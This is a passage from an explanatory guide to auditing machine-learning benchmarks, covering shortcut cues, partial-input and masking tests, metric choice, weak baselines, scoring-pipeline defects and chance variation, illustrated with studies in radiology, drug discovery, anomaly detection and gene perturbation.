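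Suppose a team wants to detect a lung disease on chest X-rays and collects 1,000 scans of sick patients and 1,000 of healthy ones from two hospitals. A specialist hospital supplies 850 scans of sick patients and 150 of healthy ones, and a general hospital supplies the rest. Each hospital's machine prints its own mark in the corner of the image, so a model could classify 85 per cent of the scans correctly from the mark alone.

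One model uses only the mark printed on each scan and scores 85 per cent. Another uses the lungs and ranks second, with 80 per cent accuracy at any hospital. A third hospital prints the same mark on every scan, so the first model gives every patient there the same answer. If half of those patients are sick, it scores 50 per cent, while the second model still scores 80 per cent.

A random split cannot reveal this, because the mark will agree with the diagnosis about as often in the held-out scans as in training, or in about 340 scans out of 400. More test scans would only make the 85 per cent figure more precise, and splitting by patient would not help, because new patients would come from the same two hospitals. If the two cues are simple yes-or-no signals with unrelated errors, the best rule that uses both follows the mark whenever they conflict. That rule also scores 85 per cent, so a model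 trained on these data gains no accuracy by learning to read the lungs as well.

Similarly, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers trained detectors on chest X-rays that came from one source for infected patients and another for everyone else. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that such systems looked accurate but failed at new hospitals because they relied on shortcuts rather than signs of disease.

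### Five tests

An auditor can look for shortcuts with five tests, starting with the cheapest.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a fail shows |
|---|---|---|
| **Metadata alone:** train a model on the hospital, machine, date or author, without the case itself | The score is near chance, so these records do not predict the label (an unrecorded cue still might) | The score is high, so a cue exists, though the leading models may not use it |
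| **Part of the input:** remove the part that the claim is about | The score is near chance, so models need the missing part | The score is close to the full model's, so the benchmark is poor evidence that models use the missing part |
| **Masking:** hide the suspected cue, then hide an equal area elsewhere | Both scores are the same, so the model does not depend on the cue | Hiding the cue lowers the score more, so the model depends on it |
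| **Subgroups:** score separately the cases where the cue and the label disagree | The model does about as well on them as on the rest | The score collapses, so the model follows the cue |
| **Another source:** score the model on data that other people collected | The score holds, so whatever the model uses also works there | The score falls, because of a shortcut or some other difference between the sources |

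The auditor needs to run metadata and partial-input models only once, because they test the benchmark itself. Masking, subgroup scores and outside data test a particular model, so the auditor has to repeat them for every model in the ranking. This takes more work, but only these checks can show that a model's rank depends on a cue that the other models don't use.

### Predicting drug activity from the chemist or the protein

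Chemists have favourite structures and proteins, and ChEMBL links each measurement to the paper it came from. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, tested whether a model could exploit these preferences. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) They trained a classifier to predict, from a molecule's structure, which of 1,815 prolific authors had published it. The right author was among the top five predictions 60 per cent of the time, against 0.15 per cent for a baseline that used only how often each author occurs.

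They then trained a second model to predict whether a molecule is active against a protein, and gave it only the author guesses and the protein's identifier. Its AUROC was 0.652, compared with 0.656 for a model that received the molecule's structure and the same identifier.

The near tie does not prove a shortcut, because the author guesses come from the structure and keep much of its information. Simple models could recover most structural features from the guesses, with a median AUROC of about 0.9. A true metadata test would use the recorded author names. The experiment shows that molecules carry a recognisable signature of the laboratory, even when the split keeps scaffolds apart. Blevins and Quigley recommend that benchmark builders keep source records, report a baseline that uses only the source, and test on authors absent from the training data.

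The partial-input test gives a clearer result for binding strength. A drug's binding depends on how the molecule fits the protein's pocket, so a model that receives only the pocket should fail. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining the Task of Bioactivity Prediction*, trained such a model on Atom3D, a benchmark of 4,463 complexes drawn from PDBbind. It matched models that received both the pocket and the molecule, and beat them in some comparisons. This happened on both of Atom3D's splits by protein sequence, at 30 and 60 per cent identity, even though such splits are designed to prevent leakage.

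This happens because typical binding strengths differ between proteins, and PDBbind has on average only one molecule per pocket. If half of the variation in binding strength lies between proteins, a rule that predicts each protein's average and ignores the molecule reaches a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71. As with pooled assays, such a rule doesn't help in choosing between two molecules for the same protein.

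Huang and colleagues therefore built a dataset with about 138 molecules per pocket and calculated the correlation within each pocket. A pocket-only model cannot score on this metric because it predicts the same value for every molecule in a pocket. They tested Uni-Mol, a pretrained network that receives both the pocket and the molecule. For Ki, its correlation was 0.485 when they pooled all the proteins but only 0.036 within a pocket. For IC50, it fell less, from 0.470 pooled to 0.345 within a pocket.

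Durant, Boyles and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly interrogating machine learning-based scoring functions*, ran the same kind of test on CASF-2016, where the lookup method had already done well. They compared five published models that use the three-dimensional structure of the complex with simple models that do not, scoring each by how well its predictions correlated with measured affinity.

| Input | CASF-2016 | Structures from 2019 or later | Same molecule on different proteins |
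|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule only | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Protein pocket only | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Both, without their arrangement in space | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Full structure (five published models) | 0.74 to 0.82 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.17 to 0.35 |

On CASF-2016, the model with no information about how the molecule sits in the pocket has the highest score, although three of the published models are within its margin of error. A time-based split barely changes these results. The last column uses 365 complexes, collected by Durant and colleagues, in which the same molecules bind different proteins with very different strengths. Knowing the molecule doesn't help there, and the molecule-only model's score drops to 0.08. The pocket-only model comes first, probably because 88 per cent of the test pockets belong to protein families that also occur in training. A strong partial-input score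 can therefore come from leakage as well as from a shortcut, and the auditor needs the checks for near-duplicates to tell which.

### Answering medical questions without the image

Developers often test vision-language models, which take both images and text, on multiple-choice questions about medical scans. A high score is supposed to show that a model can read the scan. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks with the images removed. The models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy, and the medical benchmarks were the easiest to answer without images.

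The researchers then took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it outscored every leading model they compared, including those that can process images, and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The base model was released a year before ReXVQA, so its earlier training is unlikely to have included the test questions.

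The benchmark can also mislead developers about how to train a model. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the medical model MedVLThinker's developers found that training on text alone could match or beat training on images and text. A team that followed such scores might drop the images from training.

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 7,706 questions from six medical sets, with different parts of the input removed. Thirteen configurations of open models averaged 62.6 per cent with the full input, 54.0 per cent without the image, 43.8 per cent with the image and answer options but no question, and 29.7 per cent with the options alone. Adding the image to the text raised the average by only 8.6 points.

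The wording of the prompt affects this test. GPT-5.1 did much worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they simply left the image out. When the image was simply left out, models tended to describe a nonexistent scan and reason from it, so a detailed written explanation is no evidence that a model used the image. Refusals also affect the result, because a model that declines to answer without the image looks more dependent on it than one that guesses. The auditor should remove the image without changing the prompt and report how many questions each model declined.

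Some benchmarks pass this check. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, accuracy falls close to random guessing when models don't see the image. The remaining accuracy comes mostly from cautious default answers. Without a scan, the medical model MedGemma-4B nearly always chose "no pathology seen", which is right only for normal cases.

### Comparing with chance

A blind score, measured without the images, means little until the auditor subtracts the score expected from random guessing. If a model scores 70 per cent on four-option questions with the images and 49 per cent without them, it has kept 70 per cent of its accuracy. But guessing alone would give 25 per cent, so the model has kept 24 of the 45 points it scored above chance, or 53 per cent. Asadi and colleagues report that models keep 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without images, but they do not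 correct for guessing, so their figure overstates how much the models can work out from the text.

The score a model can get without doing the task can be much higher than one divided by the number of options. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tests eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays. On the 452 questions where the finding was present, a language model that received no images scored 91.8 per cent, while always answering "yes" would score 100 per cent.

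Counting the individual questions that models can answer without the images needs even more care. MMStar is a set of 1,500 four-option questions whose creators had removed those that language models could answer without the picture. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* compared three models' accuracy on MMStar with and without the images. On 303 questions, or 20.2 per cent, their average accuracy was exactly the same both ways. This does not show that a fifth of MMStar can be answered without the images, because accuracy also stays the same when the models get a question wrong both ways.

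A model can get the same result on a question with and without its image by chance. Suppose a single model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly with images and 30 per cent without, and the two results are independent. It will be right both times on 18 per cent of the questions and wrong both times on 28 per cent, so 46 per cent will show no gain from the image.

To measure this baseline, the researchers shuffled the blind results across the questions, so that each with-image result was paired with the blind result from a random question. They moved all three models' blind results together, which preserved each model's blind accuracy and the models' tendency to fail on the same questions. The share of ties averaged 17.0 per cent over 999 shuffles, compared with 20.2 per cent in the real data. The difference of 3.2 percentage points is unlikely to be luck, since no shuffle reached 20.2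 per cent, but it is only about a sixth of that figure.

The raw share also depends heavily on which models took part. Leaving out one model at a time raised it to between 25.5 and 34.4 per cent, while the excess stayed between 3.6 and 7.7 points. A tie often means that all the models failed. On 164 of the 303 questions, all three models were wrong with and without the image, and all three were right without it on only 26. The excess was largest in mathematics and in science and technology, where a model may already know the answer. There was no excess on questions about the overall content of a picture. The researchers' method did not work on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, where blind guesses are right half the time.

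Comparing scores with chance also helps to check a repaired benchmark. Wang and colleagues filtered and edited questions to make a set of 1,000 that are hard to answer through shortcuts, and accuracy without the image dropped to 5.2 per cent. Random guessing would score 20 per cent on one of the three source sets. A score that far below chance probably means that the filter favoured questions these particular models get wrong without the image, so a new model may do better on them without reading images any better. Such filters can also collect faulty questions. With the full input, the models scored only 26.6 per cent, and when the researchers classified 70 errors, they attributed 29 to the question or its data.

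### Hiding the cue, or the evidence

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can remove that cue from the inputs and run the same model again. Such cues include hospital marks, rulers, the identification codes on scanned documents such as those in RVL-CDIP, and watermarks. Blevins and Quigley reproduce an older example in which a classifier recognised a photograph of a horse mainly from the photographer's watermark in the corner.

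In multiple-choice tests, wording can give away the correct option because question writers often make it longer and more specific than the others. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 even out the options in 306 such questions while keeping the correct answer, and average accuracy fell by 6.6 points. The edits might have made the questions harder in some other way, so they also tracked which options the models chose. Models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often, which suggests that length itself had influenced their choices.

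The reverse test hides the real evidence, which should make a good model change its answer. Lotfinia and colleagues used X-rays on which radiologists had drawn a box around the finding. They blacked out the box and, for comparison, a rectangle of the same size elsewhere, because any black patch might disturb a model. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 33.5 per cent of its correct answers when the patch covered the evidence and 5.6 per cent when it was in a far corner. It changed 15.3 per cent when the patch covered a comparable part of the chest, usually the mirror image of the box, so the corner patch was too weak a control.

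That model kept two thirds of its correct answers after the marked evidence was removed. This is suspicious but not conclusive, since a disease can leave signs outside the box. A classifier that receives only the image was right on 430 of these 452 X-rays and changed just 6.3 per cent of its correct answers when the evidence was removed.

Swapping the whole image avoids this difficulty. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with one from another patient who had the opposite diagnosis, and kept the question the same. Four systems, including the image-only classifier, changed between 48 and 60 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 18 to 26 per cent when the new patient had the same diagnosis. These systems use the image, but far from reliably. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, changed none of its answers because it answers "yes" to every question.

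Durant and colleagues made equivalent changes to drug complexes. When they placed the molecule in a randomly chosen wrong protein, or moved it at least 25 ångströms from its true position, outside the binding pocket, the models' predictions still correlated with the measured affinity. The models were evidently relying on the molecule's identity.

### Subgroups and new sources

In the hospital example, the informative subgroup is the 15 per cent of scans where the mark and the diagnosis disagree. The model that uses the mark gets none of these right, while the model that uses the lungs gets 80 per cent right.

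Scoring each hospital separately doesn't expose the problem if the auditor uses plain accuracy. At the specialist hospital, 85 per cent of the scans come from sick patients, so the first model scores 85 per cent by classifying every patient there as sick. At the general hospital, 85 per cent come from healthy patients, and the model scores 85 per cent by classifying everyone as healthy. The auditor needs balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on sick patients and its accuracy on healthy patients. By that measure, the first model scores 50 per cent at each hospital.

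A model can also rely on the evidence more in some subgroups than in others. In the masking test by Lotfinia and colleagues, the general-purpose model Gemma-4-26B changed 72 per cent of its correct answers on X-rays taken from back to front, compared with 21 per cent on those taken from front to back, the usual view for patients too ill to stand. The two groups had different mixes of disease, which may explain some of the gap.

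Testing on data from another source comes closest to real use, but the result is the hardest to interpret. When Lotfinia and colleagues moved to CheXpert, an X-ray collection from a different hospital, the accuracy of the language model without images fell from 57.5 to 47.1 per cent. The model answers "yes" to most questions, and its accuracy fell because fewer of the findings were present in the new set. It had not lost any skill, since its balanced accuracy was near chance on both sets, at 49 per cent on the first and 50 on the second. A model can also pass this test by using a cue that both sources share. If the third hospital in the example also used one machine for its specialist ward and another for everyone else, the marks might predict disease there as well.

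### When the cue is legitimate information

Doctors diagnose from more than images, and a patient's age or history may be the best evidence available, so a model that uses them is not cheating. Wang and colleagues therefore judge each cue question by question. A tube in a patient's chest may be what the question asks about, or it may give away a diagnosis that the model was meant to find in the lungs. They screened 1,347 cases that showed devices or traces of treatment and confirmed only 9 as shortcuts, with 48 borderline, so deleting every question with a suspicious cue would mostly remove sound questions.

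Whether a cue is legitimate usually depends on the written claim. A cue is legitimate if the user will have it before making the decision and it predicts the label as well in the target population as in the benchmark. The hospital mark fails the second condition when the model is used at other hospitals. Even at the original two it is of little use, because it predicts disease only to the extent that doctors have already sent their sicker patients to the specialist. Durant and colleagues similarly concede that in drug discovery, a model that has learned patterns specific to its dataset can still be useful on the kinds of molecules and proteins it trained on. A pocket-only model might help a company decide which protein to work on, but it cannot help choose a molecule.

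The same score can therefore support one claim but not another. Wang and colleagues' 62.6 per cent average is fair evidence of performance on medical exam questions with all the material supplied. For a claim about reading scans, the auditor should compare models on questions that need the scan and include a text-only model in the ranking. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with 1,976 of their questions. The best vision-language model beat the text-only model by 10.4 points of balanced accuracy, while LLaVA-Med-7B scored 50 per cent, the same as giving one answer every time.

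## Checking the metric, the scoring code and the baselines

Balanced accuracy exposed the model that relied on hospital marks, but it can pick the wrong model when the condition is rare. Suppose two models screen patients for a disease. Model A has a sensitivity of 90 per cent (it flags 90 per cent of sick patients) and a specificity of 95 per cent (it clears 95 per cent of healthy ones). Model B has a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a specificity of 99.5 per cent. A wins on balanced accuracy, by 92.5 per cent to 84.8. But in a clinic where 1 per cent of patients are sick, about 85 per cent of the patients A flags are healthy, compared with about 41 per cent for B.

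| Among 10,000 patients, 100 of them sick | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 495 | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are true (precision) | 15% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| F1 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

F1 combines precision P and sensitivity R (which machine-learning researchers call recall) as 2PR/(P + R). It favours B, and so does plain accuracy, although a model that never flags anyone would score 99.0 per cent on accuracy and beat A. Precision depends on how common the disease is. If a share p of the patients are sick, it equals

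(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

On a benchmark with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, 95 per cent of A's alarms would be true, so the problem would go unnoticed.

B isn't always the better choice, though. A finds 20 more sick patients than B but also flags about 446 more healthy ones, or about 22 extra false alarms for each extra sick patient found. That may be acceptable if the disease is fatal and the follow-up is a cheap blood test, but it may not be if the follow-up is a biopsy. Where 10 per cent of patients are sick, A raises only about two extra false alarms for each extra sick patient found. A scientist therefore needs to know the prevalence in the target population and have a rough estimate of the harm and expense of each kind of error before choosing the metric.

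### Matching the metric to the decision

The best-known guide to choosing metrics, *Metrics reloaded* (2022), comes from image analysis. A large international group of experts agreed on its framework through a Delphi process, answering several rounds of questionnaires and revising their views in between. A researcher starts by writing a "problem fingerprint", a structured description of what the user cares about, the objects in the images, the dataset and the form of the model's output. The framework then uses the fingerprint to identify suitable metrics and describes their pitfalls. It covers tasks that amount to classifying whole images, objects or pixels.

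Its companion paper, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), warns against scoring detection by counting voxels, the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional scan. Suppose a scan shows one tumour of 10,000 voxels and five of 100 voxels each. A model that outlines the large tumour perfectly but misses the other five has a voxel-level F1 of 0.98. Another model finds all six but marks only 80 per cent of each, and scores 0.89. A surgeon who needs to know how many tumours there are should prefer the second model, and a metric that counts tumours would rank it first.

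The same reasoning applies outside imaging.

| What the user does with the output | Metric that fits | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on every alarm | Sensitivity and precision at the threshold the user will set, at the real prevalence | Reporting precision from a balanced test set |
| Tests the 50 highest-ranked molecules | Number of active molecules among the top 50 | Using AUROC, which also rewards good order far down the list |
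| Weighs a predicted risk against the risk of treatment | Calibration: of the patients given a 20 per cent risk, whether about 20 per cent fall ill | Assuming that a model that ranks patients well also gives correct risks |

Researchers should choose the metric before they see the results. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs and found that each used between one and nine metrics. A researcher who computes nine can usually find one that favours the new model.

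### A metric that rewards random guesses

Engineers use anomaly detectors to flag abnormal readings from servers, spacecraft and water systems. A fault usually lasts for many consecutive readings, and an engineer alerted to one can find the rest. Researchers therefore adopted a rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any reading inside a real anomaly, the scoring code treats every reading in that anomaly as detected before calculating F1. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the rule raises the F1 of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

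The rule helps random guessers most, because a long anomaly gives them many chances to hit it. If a guesser flags each reading with probability q and an anomaly lasts L readings, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − q)^L. For q = 2 per cent and L = 200, that is 98 per cent. Each anomaly hit counts as 200 correctly flagged readings, while a false alarm counts as only one wrong reading. The table shows the effect on an invented series of 10,000 readings with five such anomalies.

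| | Random guesser | Real detector |
|---|---|---|
| What it flags | 2% of all readings | 60% of the readings in four anomalies, plus 60 normal readings |
| Ordinary F1 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that random scores reached a point-adjusted F1 of 0.965 on WADI, a benchmark dataset from a water-distribution test plant, but an ordinary F1 of only 0.109. The paper proposed a stricter rule, PA%K, which credits the whole anomaly only if the detector has flagged at least K per cent of it.

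When one warning per fault is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score, which combines the share of anomalies found with the precision over individual readings. In the invented series, the guesser's composite F-score is 0.18 and the detector's is 0.84.

Researchers have since proposed many replacements for point adjustment. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested eleven of them against detectors with no skill. For each of 250 series in a public archive, Lyu took the best score among six real detectors and checked whether a detector with no skill could reach 90 per cent of it. The results depended on how many random attempts the no-skill detector was allowed, since only its best attempt counted.

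| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (rewards flags close in time to an anomaly) | 11% of series | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC (a variant of AUROC that tolerates small timing errors) | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR (the same idea, based on precision and recall) | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K, with K at 20 per cent | 1% | 4% | 7% |

A random score's AUROC varies widely when a series contains a single anomaly, so the best of many attempts can be high. On precision-based metrics, a random score gets a value roughly equal to the share of anomalous readings, typically 0.34 per cent in this archive, and repeated attempts barely raise it. On NAB, one of five other datasets Lyu tried, a precision-based metric became exploitable after many attempts. The six real detectors are also fairly simple, and a stronger reference would lower all these percentages. Lyu advises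 researchers to report single runs or disclose the number of attempts.

Point adjustment is still in use. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) lists it among three "widely adopted" metrics, while conceding that it can overestimate performance.

### Weak baselines

Even with a sound metric, beating a poor baseline is not evidence of progress. The most thorough study of this problem concerns partial differential equations, which describe, for example, how air flows around a wing. Engineers solve them with programs that divide space into a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to solve these equations faster.

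McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two conditions for a fair comparison between a machine-learning method and a standard one. The methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be efficient for the equation being solved. Suppose a standard program takes 100 seconds to reach an error of 0.1 per cent, and a network takes one second to reach 2 per cent. The network is 100 times faster at these settings, but on a coarser grid the standard program might reach 2 per cent in half a second, which is half the time the network takes.

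A search for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard method found 82. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster, four reported that it was slower, and two reported mixed or similar results. Among the 76, 60 (79 per cent) broke at least one of the two conditions for a fair comparison, two were doubtful and 14 met both. The fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

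McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. The most cited article had reported a network up to 1,000 times faster than the standard method, but against the stronger baseline it was only seven times faster. The method in the second most cited article went from 24 times faster to ten times slower. They picked mostly well-known articles on simple problems, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field. They also relied on their own judgment of the baselines, though they gave an article the benefit of the doubt when unsure.

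Selective reporting hides many of the losses. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 winners with a random sample of 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which researchers know to be slower than standard programs on these problems. Relative speed appeared in the abstracts of 80 per cent of the winners but only 8 per cent of the neural network articles, and 88 per cent of those articles never mentioned it.

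In biology, the argument over baselines concerns gene perturbation. Biologists can switch off a gene in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of others changes. They cannot test every pair of genes, so they want models that predict the outcome. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced a prominent neural network in 2023 and compared it with another neural network, a model that passes effects along a network of genes, and a baseline that predicts no change. If most perturbations disturb cells in a similar way, a model can beat the no-change baseline by predicting that shared disturbance every time, without having learned what any particular gene does.

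A tougher baseline predicts the average of all perturbed cells in the training data, whichever gene is switched off. For a pair of genes, it can average the measured results for each gene alone. *Systema* (2025) tested such averages on ten datasets, where they performed about as well as GEARS and two other established models. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also reported that a simple method outperformed the leading neural networks.

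The widest comparison of the year came from Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They tested five foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on general data, and two other deep-learning models on single and double perturbations. None beat the simple baselines. One of those baselines predicts the whole table of gene activity as

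G W Pᵀ + b

where G describes each gene by a short list of numbers, P does the same for each perturbation, b is a constant term, and training only has to fit the weights W.

Developers have since begun to use this baseline. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* introduces a newer model and compares it with this baseline, among others. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (2026) uses separate baselines for each task, including linear models, simple statistics and a small neural network.

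A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, agrees that many benchmarks found no advantage for foundation models, but adds that several recent ones using other metrics did find one. It considers the question open. A biologist can settle it for a particular project by choosing the metric first. For example, if the aim is to find the few genes that respond unusually to a perturbation, a metric that averages over all genes may hide differences in how well the models predict those few.

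### Equal tuning and equal data

A good baseline can still lose because nobody tuned it. Most methods have settings that researchers choose by trial, such as the number of trees in a random forest. Suppose two methods each score 80 on average across their possible settings, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a researcher tries 50 settings for the new method and three for the old one, the best results will be about 84.5 and 81.7. The gap of nearly three points comes entirely from the extra attempts.

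Bernett and colleagues compared drug-response models after tuning every model, including the simple ones, through nested cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, set one aside as the test, and tried out settings on the other nine. They then scored the model with the best settings on the part they had set aside. Each part served as the test once, so they never chose settings using the data that tested them. About half of the models did not significantly beat the rule that uses only drug and cell-line averages, and for unseen cell lines none beat a tuned random forest.

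Methods tuned by the same procedure may not be tuned equally well. Bernett and colleagues searched a fixed grid of settings, which covers only a small part of the possible settings for a neural network. A better check is to plot each method's best validation score against the number of settings tried. If one method's curve is still rising when the search stops, that method's score is too low and the comparison is unfinished.

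Preprocessing also needs checking. Some drug-response studies rescale their measurements to run from 0 to 1, some express them in standard deviations, and some use their own cutoffs to sort them into "sensitive" and "resistant". If the original measurements span ten units, an error of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale is one unit on the original scale, so readers cannot compare such errors across papers. Bernett and colleagues recalculated the drug responses from the raw measurements with one program and gave every model the same values.

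When a new model comes with new input features, the auditor should give those features to the baseline too. Otherwise, a gain from better data will look like a gain from a better model.

### Defects in task descriptions and scoring code

Benchmarks that ask a model to do a piece of work instead of choosing a label can go wrong in more places. ScienceAgentBench contains 102 data-analysis tasks from fields such as biology and geoscience. Each has a written instruction, a reference solution, and a script that scores the output of the model's program. Nine subject experts helped check the tasks before release. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still found 12 defective tasks with the help of language models, all of which the benchmark's creators confirmed.

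| Where the defect was | Tasks | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 7 | Wrong input file, wrong place to save the output, wrong grouping, unclear naming, no method given, no output format given, a requirement nobody could meet |
| Reference solution | 4 | Confusion between a correlation and R², a wrong deforestation rate, contaminated test data, mismatched columns |
| Scoring script | 1 | Searched for drug names when the instruction asked for SMILES strings |

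In one task, the instruction named a file of heart recordings, but the reference solution read a different file. In the drug task, a model that followed the instruction exactly would fail, because the script searched its list of SMILES strings for names such as "Foscarnet".

The creators later released a repaired version. The success rates of three sizes of the same language model rose from 6.5, 9.1 and 14.7 per cent to 8.2, 10.3 and 15.0, and their order did not change. A specially trained variant of the smallest model fell from 43.1 to 41.2 on a different measure, so the original version had probably overstated its performance.

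A September 2026 audit of cybersecurity tests for language models found much larger effects. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. They examined every step between the question and the final score and identified 15 recurring kinds of failure. Several of them produced absurd scores:

- One benchmark stopped each model at its first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it returned nothing. Repairing this raised its score by 85.9 points.
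- Another benchmark allowed answers of only five tokens (word fragments), but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected every request. The scoring code found accidental matches in the error messages and gave the model 0.3 per cent. With a limit of 16, it scored 81.4 per cent.
- A third ignored answers that the scoring code could not read. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and received 100 per cent. Counting all 1,000 gives 0.2 per cent, and the corrected pipeline gave 70.9.

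Two of the benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, test the same skills but rank the models differently. Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that allows for ties, was 0.29 between the two rankings for rating how severe a software flaw is and 0.24 for naming the group behind an attack. Ten models form 45 pairs, so without ties these values would mean that the benchmarks order about 16 or 17 pairs differently. Berriche and colleagues attribute this largely to scoring conventions. For severity, CTI-Bench reports the average deviation from the true rating, where lower is better, while AthenaBench converts the deviation to a percentage, where higher is better. For attack groups, AthenaBench accepts or rejects each answer, while CTI-Bench also has a lenient score that credits related groups and other names for the same group, such as APT28 and Fancy Bear. The questions may also differ in difficulty,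 and the comparison does not separate that from the scoring.

Berriche and colleagues then ran all eight benchmarks through one pipeline, without changing the questions or the answers. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark, and Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on all eight. On the cybersecurity part of MMLU, the four models built for cybersecurity each fell by three to seven places, which matters to a company that picks a specialist model from a leaderboard. Other rankings are also defensible, since the common pipeline uses a language model to read the answers and ignores formatting errors. That would be the wrong choice for a company whose software needs answers in an exact format.

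### Running known answers through the pipeline

Auditors can find most of these defects by submitting answers whose correct score they know. They should use the benchmark's own code, because rewriting it may fix a defect without their noticing.

| Submission | Expected score | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The same trivial answer to every item | The value calculated by hand | A metric that rewards ignoring rare cases |
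| Random answers, submitted many times | Close to chance, even for the best attempt | Point adjustment and similar rules |
| One correct answer and blanks elsewhere | 1 divided by the number of items | Code that leaves out unreadable answers |
| Correct answers, written from the instruction alone | Full marks | Instructions that disagree with the scoring script |
| The same answers in another valid form | Full marks | Missing synonyms or too strict a format |
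| Correct answers with some errors added | Lower than before | A metric read in the wrong direction |

The correct answers must come from someone who has read only the instruction. If the auditor submits the reference solution's output instead, a task with the wrong input file will pass, because the solution and the scoring script agree.

An auditor without the code can still check a paper's arithmetic. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so a paper that reports a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent cannot also have an accuracy of 97 per cent. Destefanis and colleagues cite an audit of 100 highly cited papers, mostly on medical images, in which about 30 per cent reported mutually inconsistent figures.

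The next step is to change one pipeline setting at a time and see whether the model ranking changes. For language models, the settings include the wording and layout of the prompt, the length limit, the stop signal, the rule for extracting answers, the treatment of unreadable answers and the averaging method. For scanned documents such as those in RVL-CDIP, the text-recognition program is another setting. Papers often omit these details. In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues looked for 72 settings and could not reproduce 44 of them from the documentation alone.

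If the auditor has saved the models' raw answers, rescoring them under a different rule takes only seconds, and any difference in the scores must come from that rule. Changing the prompt or the length limit requires new answers, which may also vary by chance, so the auditor should run the original settings twice to see how much the scores move when nothing has changed.

Some repairs help only in combination. Qwen3.6 needed three at once: removing the early stop, giving the model room to finish its reasoning, and making the scoring code skip that reasoning to find the answer. An auditor who tried each repair separately could have concluded that none of them mattered. Running the pipeline once with every suspected fault repaired is therefore worthwhile.

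Two reasonable scoring methods can give opposite rankings. On RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Qwen3.6 beat Gemma-4 by 85.9 to 45.7 per cent when the code extracted the answer from each model's written response. When the code instead compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options, Gemma-4 won by 86.6 to 59.2 per cent. An analyst who will read written answers should rely on written-answer scoring, after checking that the code can extract Gemma-4's answers.

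## Testing whether a gap between two models exceeds chance

A benchmark with sound labels, a clean split and working scoring code can still rank two models in the wrong order, because chance affects every score. In *Highlighting hurdles to benchmarking machine learning methods*, Eve, Moreau and Varoquaux simulated 500 cases and compared the best possible predictor with a version they had deliberately made worse. They repeated the comparison 200 times with each of eleven procedures for setting aside a fifth of the cases as a test. The worse predictor won between 15.5 and 20.5 per cent of the time.

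### Four sources of variation

| Source | Why the score varies | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Another draw of cases might suit one model better | Resample the test items |
| Training items | Other training cases produce a different model | Retrain on new splits |
| Random initialisation | A neural network starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed | Retrain with new seeds |
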